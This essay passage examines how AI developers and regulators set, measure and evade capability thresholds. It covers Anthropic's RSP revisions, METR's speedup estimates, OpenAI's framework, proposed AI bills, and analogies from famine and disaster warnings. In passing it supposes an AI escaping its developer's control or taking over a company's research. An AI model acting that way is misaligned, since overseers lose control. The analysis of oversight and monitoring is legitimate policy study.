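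*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the rewrite, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made commitments it couldn't back out of. But it points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The old promise was therefore weaker than many people believed.

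Anthropic's explanation fits the last row of the commitment model. If the company expected others to follow when it drew its lines in 2023, stopping at them would have seemed worthwhile. If it now expects to stop alone, it sees much less benefit, so it would probably break the promise even if everyone were watching. Redrawing a line openly is better than breaking it quietly. But the company judged whether stopping was still worthwhile when it stood to lose from stopping, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its reason was good or just convenient.

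Outsiders also struggle to tell when a line has moved. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum discussion of an earlier revision, one participant concluded from the wording that Anthropic hadn't clearly changed its policy. A critic who had been saying otherwise apologized and issued corrections. If people who read these documents as a hobby can't agree on whether a company has moved its line, voters are unlikely to notice, and the expected penalty for moving it is small.

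### Just under two

Numerical thresholds are hard to apply when measurements are rough, and the company's threshold of doubled progress soon had this problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the updated threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2." A private version, shown to METR, gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

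In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a separate METR assessment put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range could support either answer on whether the models had crossed the threshold. In the press, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave only the central estimate, reporting that the company was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier.

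On November 10, shortly before its stock market debut, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts doublings the company expects as well as those it has observed.

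This complicates the critics' account. The April and July revisions ruled out readings under which AI would have crossed the line more easily, yet Anthropic still announced the crossing four months after the July revision, before it had seen a doubling from its current models. It had a legal reason to be frank, since American companies can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus. It also had less to lose by then, and a company will admit more readily that it has crossed a line if the admission doesn't oblige it to stop. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold requires an outside review of any risk report that leaves out important information. It requires a delay in development only in particular circumstances, such as when Anthropic is clearly ahead of all its competitors or when they all have strong safety measures.

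People who design triggers therefore face a trade-off. A demanding response gives the company a strong reason to dispute the measurement or reword the threshold, while a mild one makes an honest announcement more likely but leads to little action. Having outsiders judge whether a threshold has been crossed would ease the trade-off. METR's access to Anthropic is a step in that direction, although Anthropic still decides whether it has met its threshold.

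Kydland and Prescott's idea of delaying rule changes would also help. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, and the company publishes each new version no later than the day it takes effect. The company could instead promise that any change making a threshold harder to cross would take effect only after six months. The delay would let it correct mistakes while preventing it from moving a line that its next model was about to cross.

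### OpenAI's fivefold test

OpenAI attached a more demanding response to its own line and made the line harder to reach. Under its first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, a model could reach the "critical" level of autonomy by doing AI research on its own, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing. Since the framework was rewritten in April 2025, a model is critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if AI produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had worked out sufficient safeguards.

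OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to set clearer priorities and focus on risks it could measure. The new speed test is easier to check than the old wording, but it would be met late. If "several months" means four, AI would have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the company had to stop. The test for a superhuman scientist might be met sooner, though it would be easier to dispute. Anthropic's threshold is met when progress becomes twice as fast, while OpenAI's speed test requires it to be five times as fast. A legislator who heard that one company had crossed its line could therefore learn almost nothing about whether the other was near its own.

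In 2025, OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks have really changed and announce what it is doing, which would at least make the change easy to notice. But both companies' commitments now depend partly on what their rivals do, and the limits that Pachocki proposed for the whole industry, as Stanciuc reported, still do not include a number.

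### Fourteen days

Anthropic drew a different sort of line on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements, including the cooling-off period before developers use a new model for AI research. He thinks self-improvement is a matter of degree, though people treat it as something AI either does or doesn't do. At one end, companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up their chips, and at the other, a model might someday build its own successor without anyone understanding how. Since no obvious point on that scale separates safe from dangerous, he would instead limit when developers can start using a new model for this work.

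Amodei suggests that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. During that time it won't use a frontier-advancing model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it can still use the model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Amodei has said he may lengthen the company's wait over time.

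Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the offer nearly left him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 days, and the waits Amodei proposes for legislation would give it 360 to 540. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do, and he wants Anthropic to stop altogether.

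Häggström acknowledges that even 84 days overstates the delay, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. The company could keep using its previous model. If the new model would double the pace of research, 14 days with the old one would still produce seven days' worth of progress at the new pace. Each wait would then delay research by seven days, and all six would delay it by 42.

The best argument for a fixed wait is that it slows AI down more when progress is faster. In the 17-month scenario of Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months and the ninth takes about 15 days. If each doubling came with a new model, a 14-day wait would add about a tenth to the time for the first doubling and nearly double the time for the ninth. A 60-day wait would be as long as the fourth doubling. Even a short wait would therefore keep AI from advancing several generations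 in a few weeks, which is what Amodei most wants to prevent. But a company would also have the most to gain from breaking its promise when progress is that fast.

The rule is easy to understand, and anyone inside Anthropic can check part of it by counting to 14. The company still has to decide which models advance the frontier, when their training has ended, and whether a piece of research is meant to improve capabilities or safety. If a model finds a bug in the company's training software while looking for security flaws, fixing the bug might improve both. METR's staff, who have access similar to an employee's, could spot obvious violations, but they would have to use judgment in cases like this.

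The promise will probably hold for now because it is easy to keep. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so he would face only a small penalty for ending them. He would need little more than the excuse that Levendusky and Horowitz tested, new information, which experiments are meant to produce. Outsiders can still hold Anthropic to a few dates. It has said that it will extend the delay in training its next model if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it plans to publish policy proposals on the pace of development by the middle of the month.

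A law would bind more tightly, because a company can't repeal it and a regulator can impose a fine whether or not voters are paying attention. It also helps that Amodei would let the agency lengthen the wait but doesn't propose letting it shorten the wait, so companies that wanted a shorter one would have to persuade legislators to change the law. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had obeyed every rule, a proposal that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and strongly supports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If legislators had put the line in the wrong place, a careless company that caused harm without crossing it would avoid the penalty for crossing but would still be liable.

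No such law exists yet, and only Anthropic has promised to wait. Keeping that promise will hurt Anthropic commercially the first time a competitor releases a stronger model during those 14 days.

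## How officials avoid blame under each kind of warning

An official who acts on a warning about AI may be blamed if the action is expensive and the danger never appears. *Blame avoidance* means choosing actions, rules or wording to limit criticism of oneself. It affects how officials respond to a warning and whether they let anyone set up a clear one.

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a decision makes 1,000 people $100 richer and another 1,000 people $100 poorer, the second group is more likely to remember it on election day. Politicians therefore keep awkward issues off the agenda, pass decisions to someone else, or find a scapegoat.

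*The Blame Game* (2011), by the political scientist Christopher Hood, describes three ways officials avoid blame: they shape how events are presented, give someone else responsibility, or choose rules that leave them no discretion. A minister who receives alarming figures about AI research automation could call them preliminary, hand them to a commission of experts, or point to a law under which the government acts only once an index reaches 75. Fear of blame can also do good, since a minister who expects a public inquiry after a disaster has a reason to read the figures.

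### What a dollar of prevention earns

If a minister orders a company to stop training a model, the company's losses are in the news the next day. If the order prevents a disaster, the company can still say that there would have been no disaster without it.

Voters gave American presidents much the same incentive on floods and storms, according to *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). The paper compared federal disaster spending in almost every US county with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

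That was a poor use of money, because preparedness worked. By their estimate, an extra 1 percent of preparedness spending over two election cycles, or $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar saved about $7.37 in that cycle. Flood defenses keep working in later cycles, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. After allowing for both, each dollar saves about $5.00 in the first cycle, $3.40 in the second, $2.30 in the third and so on, or about $15 in all. This is an average over past projects, and the next project might save less if the government has already done the most urgent ones.

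Voters may not have been as shortsighted as this suggests. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Grants to local governments for clearing debris won no more votes than flood control did. Voters may simply have liked receiving money. If so, officials might still win few votes for preventing an AI disaster, since prevention doesn't involve paying individuals.

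Others think voters do care about prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes research from 2022, adds that legislators typically assume they don't. Even if legislators are wrong about voters, they will hold back on prevention until somebody corrects them.

### When the rule decides

A clear line can protect officials who want to act. For a decade after 1977, Congress closed almost no major military bases, because every closure would have angered voters in some member's district. In 1988 it gave the choice to a commission, whose list would take effect as a whole unless Congress rejected it. Members could then protest the loss of their own base without stopping the closures. All five lists from such commissions between 1988 and 2005 took effect.

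An AI trigger could work the same way. If the law required the commerce secretary to block a model once evaluators certified that AI had crossed some threshold, the secretary could tell an angry company that the law left no choice. With only a dashboard, the secretary would have to defend the decision personally, and the company would point to whichever figure had improved.

But a line also lets critics name the date on which an official should have acted. Officials can anticipate this, so they have reasons to refuse to set a line, to set one that is unlikely to be crossed soon, or to control who announces a crossing.

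American officials did the last of these in 1994, when militias in Rwanda were murdering hundreds of thousands of Tutsi. For weeks they avoided calling it genocide. A Defense Department discussion paper warned that a finding of genocide could commit the government to "actually 'do something.'" Ten years later, Secretary of State Colin Powell did use the word, about Darfur in western Sudan, but told the Senate that "no new action is dictated by this determination." Officials found the word easier to use once they had decided that it didn't commit them to anything. They could likewise find it easier to acknowledge that AI has reached a milestone if no response is attached to it.

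### Twenty percent, thirty percent, two deaths

Famine is the best case for studying how officials treat a line, because it has a numerical definition and governments hate to hear that they have one. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies and aid organizations, rates hunger from Phase 1 (minimal) to Phase 5 (famine). An area is in famine, according to FEWS NET (2024), a famine-warning network that the US government funds, when it meets three conditions:

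- At least 20 percent of the population faces an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a district of 100,000 people, the last condition means 20 deaths a day. An area can fail to qualify as a famine even though many people there are starving. The IPC (2025) can place households in Phase 5, which it calls "catastrophe" at the household level, when too few people have died for it to classify the area as in famine.

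A famine alarm that depends on deaths comes late. De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey, in *Rethinking current famine classification*, point out that in the western Netherlands in 1944, rations fell below subsistence three months before deaths began to rise. They also object that the same death rate represents a larger increase in some places than in others. Before the war that began in October 2023, fewer than 0.1 people per 10,000 died each day in Gaza, so the death rate there would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the famine threshold, compared with six or seven times in rural Somalia.

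### Too many areas just under the line

*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Michelson and colleagues, 2025) examines a threshold below famine, because famines are too rare for statistical analysis. An area moves from Phase 2 ("stressed") to Phase 3 ("crisis") when at least 20 percent of its people are in crisis or worse. Phase 3 signals to donors that the area urgently needs help. Working groups of local and international analysts estimate the percentage in private, using surveys, food prices and other evidence.

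If analysts ignored the 20 percent threshold, the number of areas should change smoothly from one percentage to the next. To test this, Lentz and colleagues grouped nearly 10,000 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023 into steps of 5 percentage points, then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the steps around the threshold. At 15 percent, just below the threshold, there were 46 percent more assessments than the curve predicted. There were 3 percent fewer than predicted at 20 percent, which could be chance, 15 percent fewer at 25 percent, and 19 percent fewer at 30 percent. The surplus below the threshold was about as large as the shortfall at and above it, which suggests that analysts had moved areas down across it.

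They also checked the estimates against the household surveys the analysts had used, which they could get for 1,849 assessments. Averaging the survey indicators put 293.1 million people in crisis or worse, compared with the analysts' 226.9 million, so the analysts may have missed more than one hungry person in five. But by a rough calculation, the clustering around the threshold explains only about 6.5 percent of the gap. Most of the undercounting happened where it did not change the phase.

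Analysts may have had innocent reasons for lowering their estimates. They may have expected food aid to arrive, though Lentz and colleagues could test this only in Afghanistan and found weak evidence for it. Analysts may also know which indicators are misleading in their own country, since eating wild plants is normal in some places and a sign of desperation in others. But leaving out any one indicator didn't change the result.

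Caution fits the data better, because the undercounting was worse where the indicators disagreed and disappeared for Phase 4 and above, where the guidance is clearer. In the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*, Michelson says that the groups "tend to take a more conservative approach" when indicators conflict.

This caution is surprising, because a higher phase brings in money, which seems to give analysts a reason to exaggerate. In more than 20 interviews, Lentz and colleagues found that donors and other users commonly believed the numbers were inflated, and none worried that they were too low. That suspicion may explain the caution. When readers expect exaggeration, an analyst is more likely to get into trouble for a number that looks too high than for one that is too low, which few people will notice. This remains a guess, because nobody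 has observed the meetings. The study covers the line for crisis and includes only one famine, so it can't show whether analysts hold back from declaring famine.

AI evaluators could face the same pressure. Anthropic's August estimate of a speedup just under its threshold of 2 is not proof of this by itself. If several companies kept reporting speedups of 1.8 and 1.9 and hardly any reported 2.1, a regulator could apply the same test to their estimates, but it would need far more reports than a handful of companies produce in a year.

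### Who controls the data

A simpler way for governments to stay below the line is to keep analysts from measuring. Sudan's government suspended its work with the IPC, a hunger-monitoring system, on December 23, 2024, a day before the IPC was due to report that famine had spread to five areas. In its letter, the government complained of unreliable reports that undermined the country's "sovereignty and dignity," according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024). The government also led the IPC's analysis group in Sudan, and Reuters found that it had delayed an earlier finding of famine at the Zamzam camp by months. Ethiopia's government stopped working with the IPC in 2021 after a finding that 350,000 people faced catastrophic hunger.

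In Gaza, the argument was about how to make up for missing data. On August 22, 2025, the Famine Review Committee, the experts who check the IPC's famine findings, confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate. Aid organizations had planned a representative survey during the ceasefire early that year, but fighting resumed before they did it. The committee therefore relied on health workers' measurements of children's upper arms. Arm measurements find fewer malnourished children than the usual comparison of weight with height, so the committee used a threshold of 15 percent instead of 30.

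The two sides disagreed about how to convert one measure to the other. In surveys from the region, the committee found that weight and height identified 1.9 times as many malnourished children as arm measurements did, so a 30 percent threshold for weight and height corresponds to about 16 percent for arm measurements. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) put the ratio at 1.3, which gives a threshold of about 23 percent, and called the committee's line far too permissive. The committee stood by its finding in its reply, *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (IPC Famine Review Committee, 2025). It had used 15 percent in all five of its reviews of Gaza since March 2024, and four of them had not found famine. Alex de Waal, a famine specialist, told the BBC that Israel had refused to allow data collection and then complained about the quality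 of the data.

The committee also described a cycle in Gaza. Restrictions on supplies made hunger worse, the IPC issued an alert, more supplies came in, and malnutrition receded slightly from the famine line. After a few months, supplies fell again. The committee didn't say that anyone had planned this, but a government that fears a famine declaration has a reason to do just enough to avoid it and much less reason to do more. An AI company could likewise improve its monitoring whenever an evaluator was about to declare a line crossed, then cut back.

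A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks wrong afterward, because the disaster never happens. The committee argues that a famine forecast has succeeded in such a case, but officials can just as easily say that the forecasters exaggerated.

Both the people who fund a warning and those it embarrasses can apply pressure. In December 2024, FEWS NET warned that famine was likely in northern Gaza within months. The US Agency for International Development, which funded the network, asked it to withdraw the report, and it did. Knickmeyer (2024), in *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*, reports that the agency said it had raised doubts about the population figures before publication and that FEWS NET had not resolved them, while critics saw an attempt to protect an ally.

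The population did matter, because the famine threshold is two deaths a day if 10,000 people remain in an area and 15 if 75,000 remain. FEWS NET expected between 2 and 15 deaths a day and said its conclusion held even for a population of 10,000. The agency may have had a sound technical objection, but outsiders could not tell whether it would have objected as strongly if the warning had embarrassed a rival government.

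AI companies control most of the data on their own research, so the same tactics could work against an AI milestone. The IPC partly counters these tactics by letting analysts report "famine likely" when they lack data on one of the conditions but the rest of the evidence points to famine. An AI rule could go further and treat a line as crossed when a company refuses to supply the figures, so that companies would no longer benefit from hiding them.

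### Five months before the Ebola alarm

In 2014 the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), after hearing from a committee of experts, could either declare a "public health emergency of international concern" or not declare one. A higher level, the "pandemic emergency," was added in September 2025. Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014, and by June the charity Doctors Without Borders was warning that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an emergency on August 8, by which time countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths.

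The Associated Press later obtained internal emails and memos showing that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June. They worried that it would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. One memo included the warning that a declaration "could be seen as a hostile act." WHO had also recently been blamed for the opposite mistake. It declared a swine flu emergency in 2009, and critics accused it of exaggerating when the disease turned out to be fairly mild.

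An independent panel that reviewed WHO's response in 2015 called the delay unjustifiable. But the officials' worry about economic damage had some basis, since the panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member countries had imposed travel bans or other restrictions that WHO hadn't recommended. The panel suggested adding an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could raise concern without using its only alarm. The staged scale for AI described earlier would have the same advantage, because an official who is afraid to declare Level 4 may still be willing to declare Level 2.

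An earlier alarm might not have stopped the epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people. Large-scale American military help began only in September, more than a month after the emergency was officially declared.

### Blame when there is no line

A dashboard of indicators makes blame harder to assign. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster after four consecutive quarterly reports showed that people were checking less of its work. The company can say that it sent every figure on time, the regulator can say that no figure had crossed a limit, and the chair of the congressional committee can say that nobody had asked for a hearing. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any of them responsible, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands.

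In the summer of 2001, American intelligence agencies had something like a dashboard of warning signs, with separate reports suggesting that al-Qaeda was planning an attack. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later said that "the system was blinking red." The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found failures across the government and wrote that it had not aimed to assign individual blame.

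The record still caused trouble for President Bush. On August 6, 2001, he received a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US." The White House released it in April 2004, under pressure from the commission, and critics have quoted the title ever since. Bush won reelection that November, so the damage had limits. But his critics had to wait more than two and a half years to quote the secret briefing, whereas critics could quote a published dashboard on the day of a disaster.

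Famine reports have also become this kind of record. CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* counts five IPC assessments of Gaza before the famine finding of August 2025. The IPC had warned in March 2024 that famine was imminent, so no government could later claim that it hadn't been told. Lentz and colleagues note that people have submitted IPC estimates as evidence to the International Court of Justice.

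That gives officials a reason to prevent the record from being made. Of 65 countries and territories selected for a global report on food crises, 18 had no usable data on acute hunger, according to the World Bank. The reasons given in the report were restrictions on collecting or sharing data, lack of money, and low priority. AI companies that publish dashboards voluntarily can also drop an embarrassing figure from the next edition, which would be much harder if a law specified which figures to publish.

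Officials who plan to deflect blame after a disaster may be misjudging the public. Miller and Reeves's *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* found in experiments that people thought better of leaders who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of leaders who tried to shift it. The rules for a dashboard could build on this by requiring a named official to sign a public reply to each edition, with reasons for acting or waiting. The official could still choose to wait, but responsibility for that choice would no longer be spread across many people.

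### Who would announce that AI had crossed the line

AI companies currently announce themselves when they have crossed a line, as Anthropic did on November 10. The bills now before Congress would involve outsiders, but differ on who those outsiders would work for.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, who supports the bill, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, as quoted by Capitol Releases. Competition might make verifiers better at their work, but if companies choose their own verifiers, it might also make them more lenient, since a verifier who says that AI has crossed a line may lose the client.

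Anthropic's draft bill tries to limit this problem. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found a listed imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. This duty would protect the evaluator, who could tell the company that the law required the report. It would also give an official a dated warning, making it riskier for that official to do nothing.

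But the following year, a company could still replace an evaluator it disliked. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had similar power, since they chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In an experiment, the researchers took a random group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. An AI law could copy all three changes, though random assignment would be harder because few organizations are qualified to do the work.

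Anthropic's draft bill also sets a high threshold. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. An AI system that took over all of a company's research wouldn't meet that test unless it also created one of these dangers. An official who waited could nearly always say that the risk wasn't yet imminent. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

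Government evaluators wouldn't depend on fees from companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposal that relied on private assessors, noted that there are only about five leading developers and that a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent. It also warned that such a requirement would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. But government evaluators answer to political superiors, and if the president had promised that AI would bring growth, they could come under the kind of pressure that critics saw in the withdrawal of the FEWS NET report.

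The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, making it harder to hide data from them. Bank regulators have long worked this way, with mixed results. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision before the financial crisis and found that its examiners had often deferred to the banks. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but they would lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes them useful.

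Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would change officials' incentives the most, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. An official would have to sign that approval, and everyone would know who had signed if the model then caused a disaster. Under the other proposals, a model goes ahead unless an official stops it, so an official who does nothing has made no visible decision.

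American drug regulators already work under a rule like this. They take far more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, because people can identify the patients a drug hurt but usually not those who died waiting for one. AI officials would probably become cautious too, and might hold up harmless models for months. The approval would also come too late to prevent some of the dangers of research automation, since a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it.

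## Whether many measures make it easier to justify waiting

Officials who aren't trying to dodge blame can also put off a decision because they sincerely believe the figures allow it. With enough indicators, at least one will nearly always look reassuring, and an official who would rather wait can decide that only that one matters. This is the usual complaint about dashboards. People tend to read evidence as supporting the conclusion they already prefer, and they seldom notice that they are doing it. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*.

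### Eight chances to find a calm figure

Suppose AI research is getting out of control, and each indicator on a dashboard independently has an 80 percent chance of showing it. With one indicator, there is a 20 percent chance of a calm reading. With eight, the chance that all of them show the danger is about 17 percent (0.8⁸), so the chance of at least one calm reading rises to about 83 percent.

Having many indicators also helps people who are eager to act. If there is no danger, but each of eight indicators gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time, these people can find at least one alarming figure in 57 percent of cases.

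| Number of indicators | Danger is real: chance of at least one calm reading | No danger: chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 59% | 34% |
| 8 | 83% | 57% |
| 16 | 97% | 81% |

With many measures, people who want the government to act and people who want it to wait can each find a figure that supports their position. Those who want to wait have an advantage, because the government does nothing if neither side wins the argument.

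The table assumes that an error in one indicator doesn't make an error in another more likely. Real indicators overlap, because a company that miscounted its AI agents' work would get several figures wrong at once. If all eight always moved together, they would act as one, and the chance of at least one calm reading would fall to 20 percent. For a case in between, suppose a shared fault makes all eight look calm one time in ten, and otherwise their errors are independent. If each still shows the danger 80 percent of the time overall, the chance of at least one calm reading is about 65 percent.

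One reassuring figure is poor evidence of safety. On average, 1.6 of the eight indicators look reassuring even when the danger is real, compared with 7.2 when there is no danger. Anyone who sees six alarming figures and two reassuring ones should therefore be very worried. The arithmetic shows only that people will usually have an excuse to wait, and experiments are needed to find out whether they use it.

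### When politicians got more evidence

Martin Baekgaard and colleagues tested elected politicians for *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019). In November 2014 they emailed all 2,445 members of Denmark's city councils, and 954 took part. Danish politicians disagree about whether private companies should provide public services, so the researchers first asked the councilors what they thought about it.

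Some of the councilors then compared parents' satisfaction with two imaginary schools. They saw the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents and had to work out the percentages themselves. In an invented example, one school has 300 satisfied parents and 100 dissatisfied ones, and the other has 84 and 16. The first has more satisfied parents, but the second has a higher satisfaction rate, 84 percent to 75. The experiment used the same percentages, so there was only one right answer.

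When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three quarters of the councilors answered correctly, whatever they thought of private services. When the researchers labeled one school public and the other private, councilors' accuracy depended on which side the figures favored. In this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, 84 to 98 percent of councilors with the strongest views answered correctly if the figures favored their side, but only 38 to 61 percent did if the figures favored the other side.

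Another experiment in the same survey, closer to the question about dashboards, had councilors compare a public and a private rehabilitation center using results for one, three or five kinds of injury. The same center always did better, with a success rate of about 83 percent against 75, so the extra results only confirmed the answer. The gap in accuracy between councilors who would like the answer and those who wouldn't grew from 28 percentage points with one set of results to 50 with five, although Baekgaard and colleagues had expected the extra results to reduce the bias. Most of the growth came from those who liked the answer, whose accuracy rose from 77 to 92 percent, while the others' accuracy barely changed.

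Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* reports that the more evidence politicians had, the more they relied on their prior attitudes. But the increase was statistically significant only when the private center did better, and only between one set of results and five. Among 1,006 ordinary Danes, the amount of evidence made no clear difference. The safer conclusion is that extra evidence failed to reduce the bias.

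These experiments may understate the problem for AI, because all their figures pointed the same way, while those on a real dashboard will usually be mixed. They may also overstate it, because a dashboard can print the percentages so that readers don't have to calculate them. Bias may also be weaker on AI than on more heated subjects. The ordinary Danes showed bias about schools, a heated subject in Denmark, but not about roads, and views on regulating AI don't yet follow party lines, at least in the survey by Lundgren and Tallberg.

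### The measure that flatters

A minister who reads an AI dashboard is often judging the government's own work, and a company executive is judging the company's. In *Reluctant to change*, Audia and Brion (2006) studied people in this position by asking participants to play a manager and giving them two measures of performance, one more important than the other. Established theories predicted that managers would worry most about whichever measure showed poor performance.

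When the main measure looked bad, the participants made fewer changes if the less important measure looked good than if both looked bad. When the main measure looked good, a bad result on the other hardly affected them. A field study by the same researchers had similar results. In 2012, Alexander Jordan and Audia built a broader theory on such findings. They argued that people who get poor results often shift from trying to fix the problem to protecting their self-image, for example by changing their minds about which goal matters most.

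Managers may also unwittingly compare their company with others that make it look good, and so fail to see that it needs to change, according to IESE Insight. If an AI company's staff check less of its agents' work each quarter, its managers could still be reassured by comparing it with a rival that checks even less.

The freedom to choose among the figures in the table therefore probably favors waiting. Critics of a company or a government have a motive to look for an alarming figure, but the people with a motive to look for a reassuring one are usually those who decide whether to act.

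### The summer of 2001

In the months before the September 11 attacks, American officials had many warnings, and in hindsight it is hard to understand how they missed the plot. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about an "inordinate number" of people of interest to investigators at flight schools in Arizona. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student in Minnesota whose instructors had become suspicious. Later that month officials realized that two known al-Qaeda operatives had entered the United States, and the FBI began looking for them.

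Some signs were also reassuring. Most of the intelligence pointed to attacks overseas. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wondered whether Osama bin Laden was only trying to see how the United States would react. At the end of July, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, reported that the surge in intelligence about an imminent attack had stopped, though he urged the government to stay alert. An official who wanted to relax in August could have accurately cited Clarke's report that the surge had stopped.

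The best defense of these officials comes from research on earlier surprises. Roberta Wohlstetter wrote in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that the difficulty in 1941 was picking out the relevant signals from a mass of irrelevant ones, which she called noise. The relevant signals look clear afterward because people know what happened. The United States had broken Japan's diplomatic code and expected war, but many signs pointed to Southeast Asia. The army's commander in Hawaii did respond to a warning, but he thought the threat was sabotage. He had his planes parked close together so they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier for Japanese pilots to hit.

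In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts concluded that intelligence failures are inevitable. Leaders stop listening if analysts warn them about every ambiguous sign, but analysts who wait for certainty warn them too late. He also doubted the popular remedy of giving leaders several competing analyses, because they could then pick the one they already agreed with.

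Hindsight also distorts the case because no commission investigates a summer in which similar warnings come to nothing. Nobody therefore knows how often government action on such warnings would have been unnecessary.

Wohlstetter's argument is a good defense of officials' failure to work out the plot, but a weaker defense of how little they did, because they already believed that some large attack was coming. The commission that investigated the attacks found that domestic agencies never mobilized against the threat and had no direction or plan. They might have tightened airport security even without knowing which flights were in danger. Governments may likewise never be able to tell from a dashboard of indicators exactly how AI will cause harm, but they could still decide beforehand what to do if the indicators worsen overall.

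### What Anthropic's redactions hid

A dashboard can make waiting easier to justify because its figures are complicated or because some of them are secret. These problems are easy to confuse but need different remedies. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was both complicated and partly secret.

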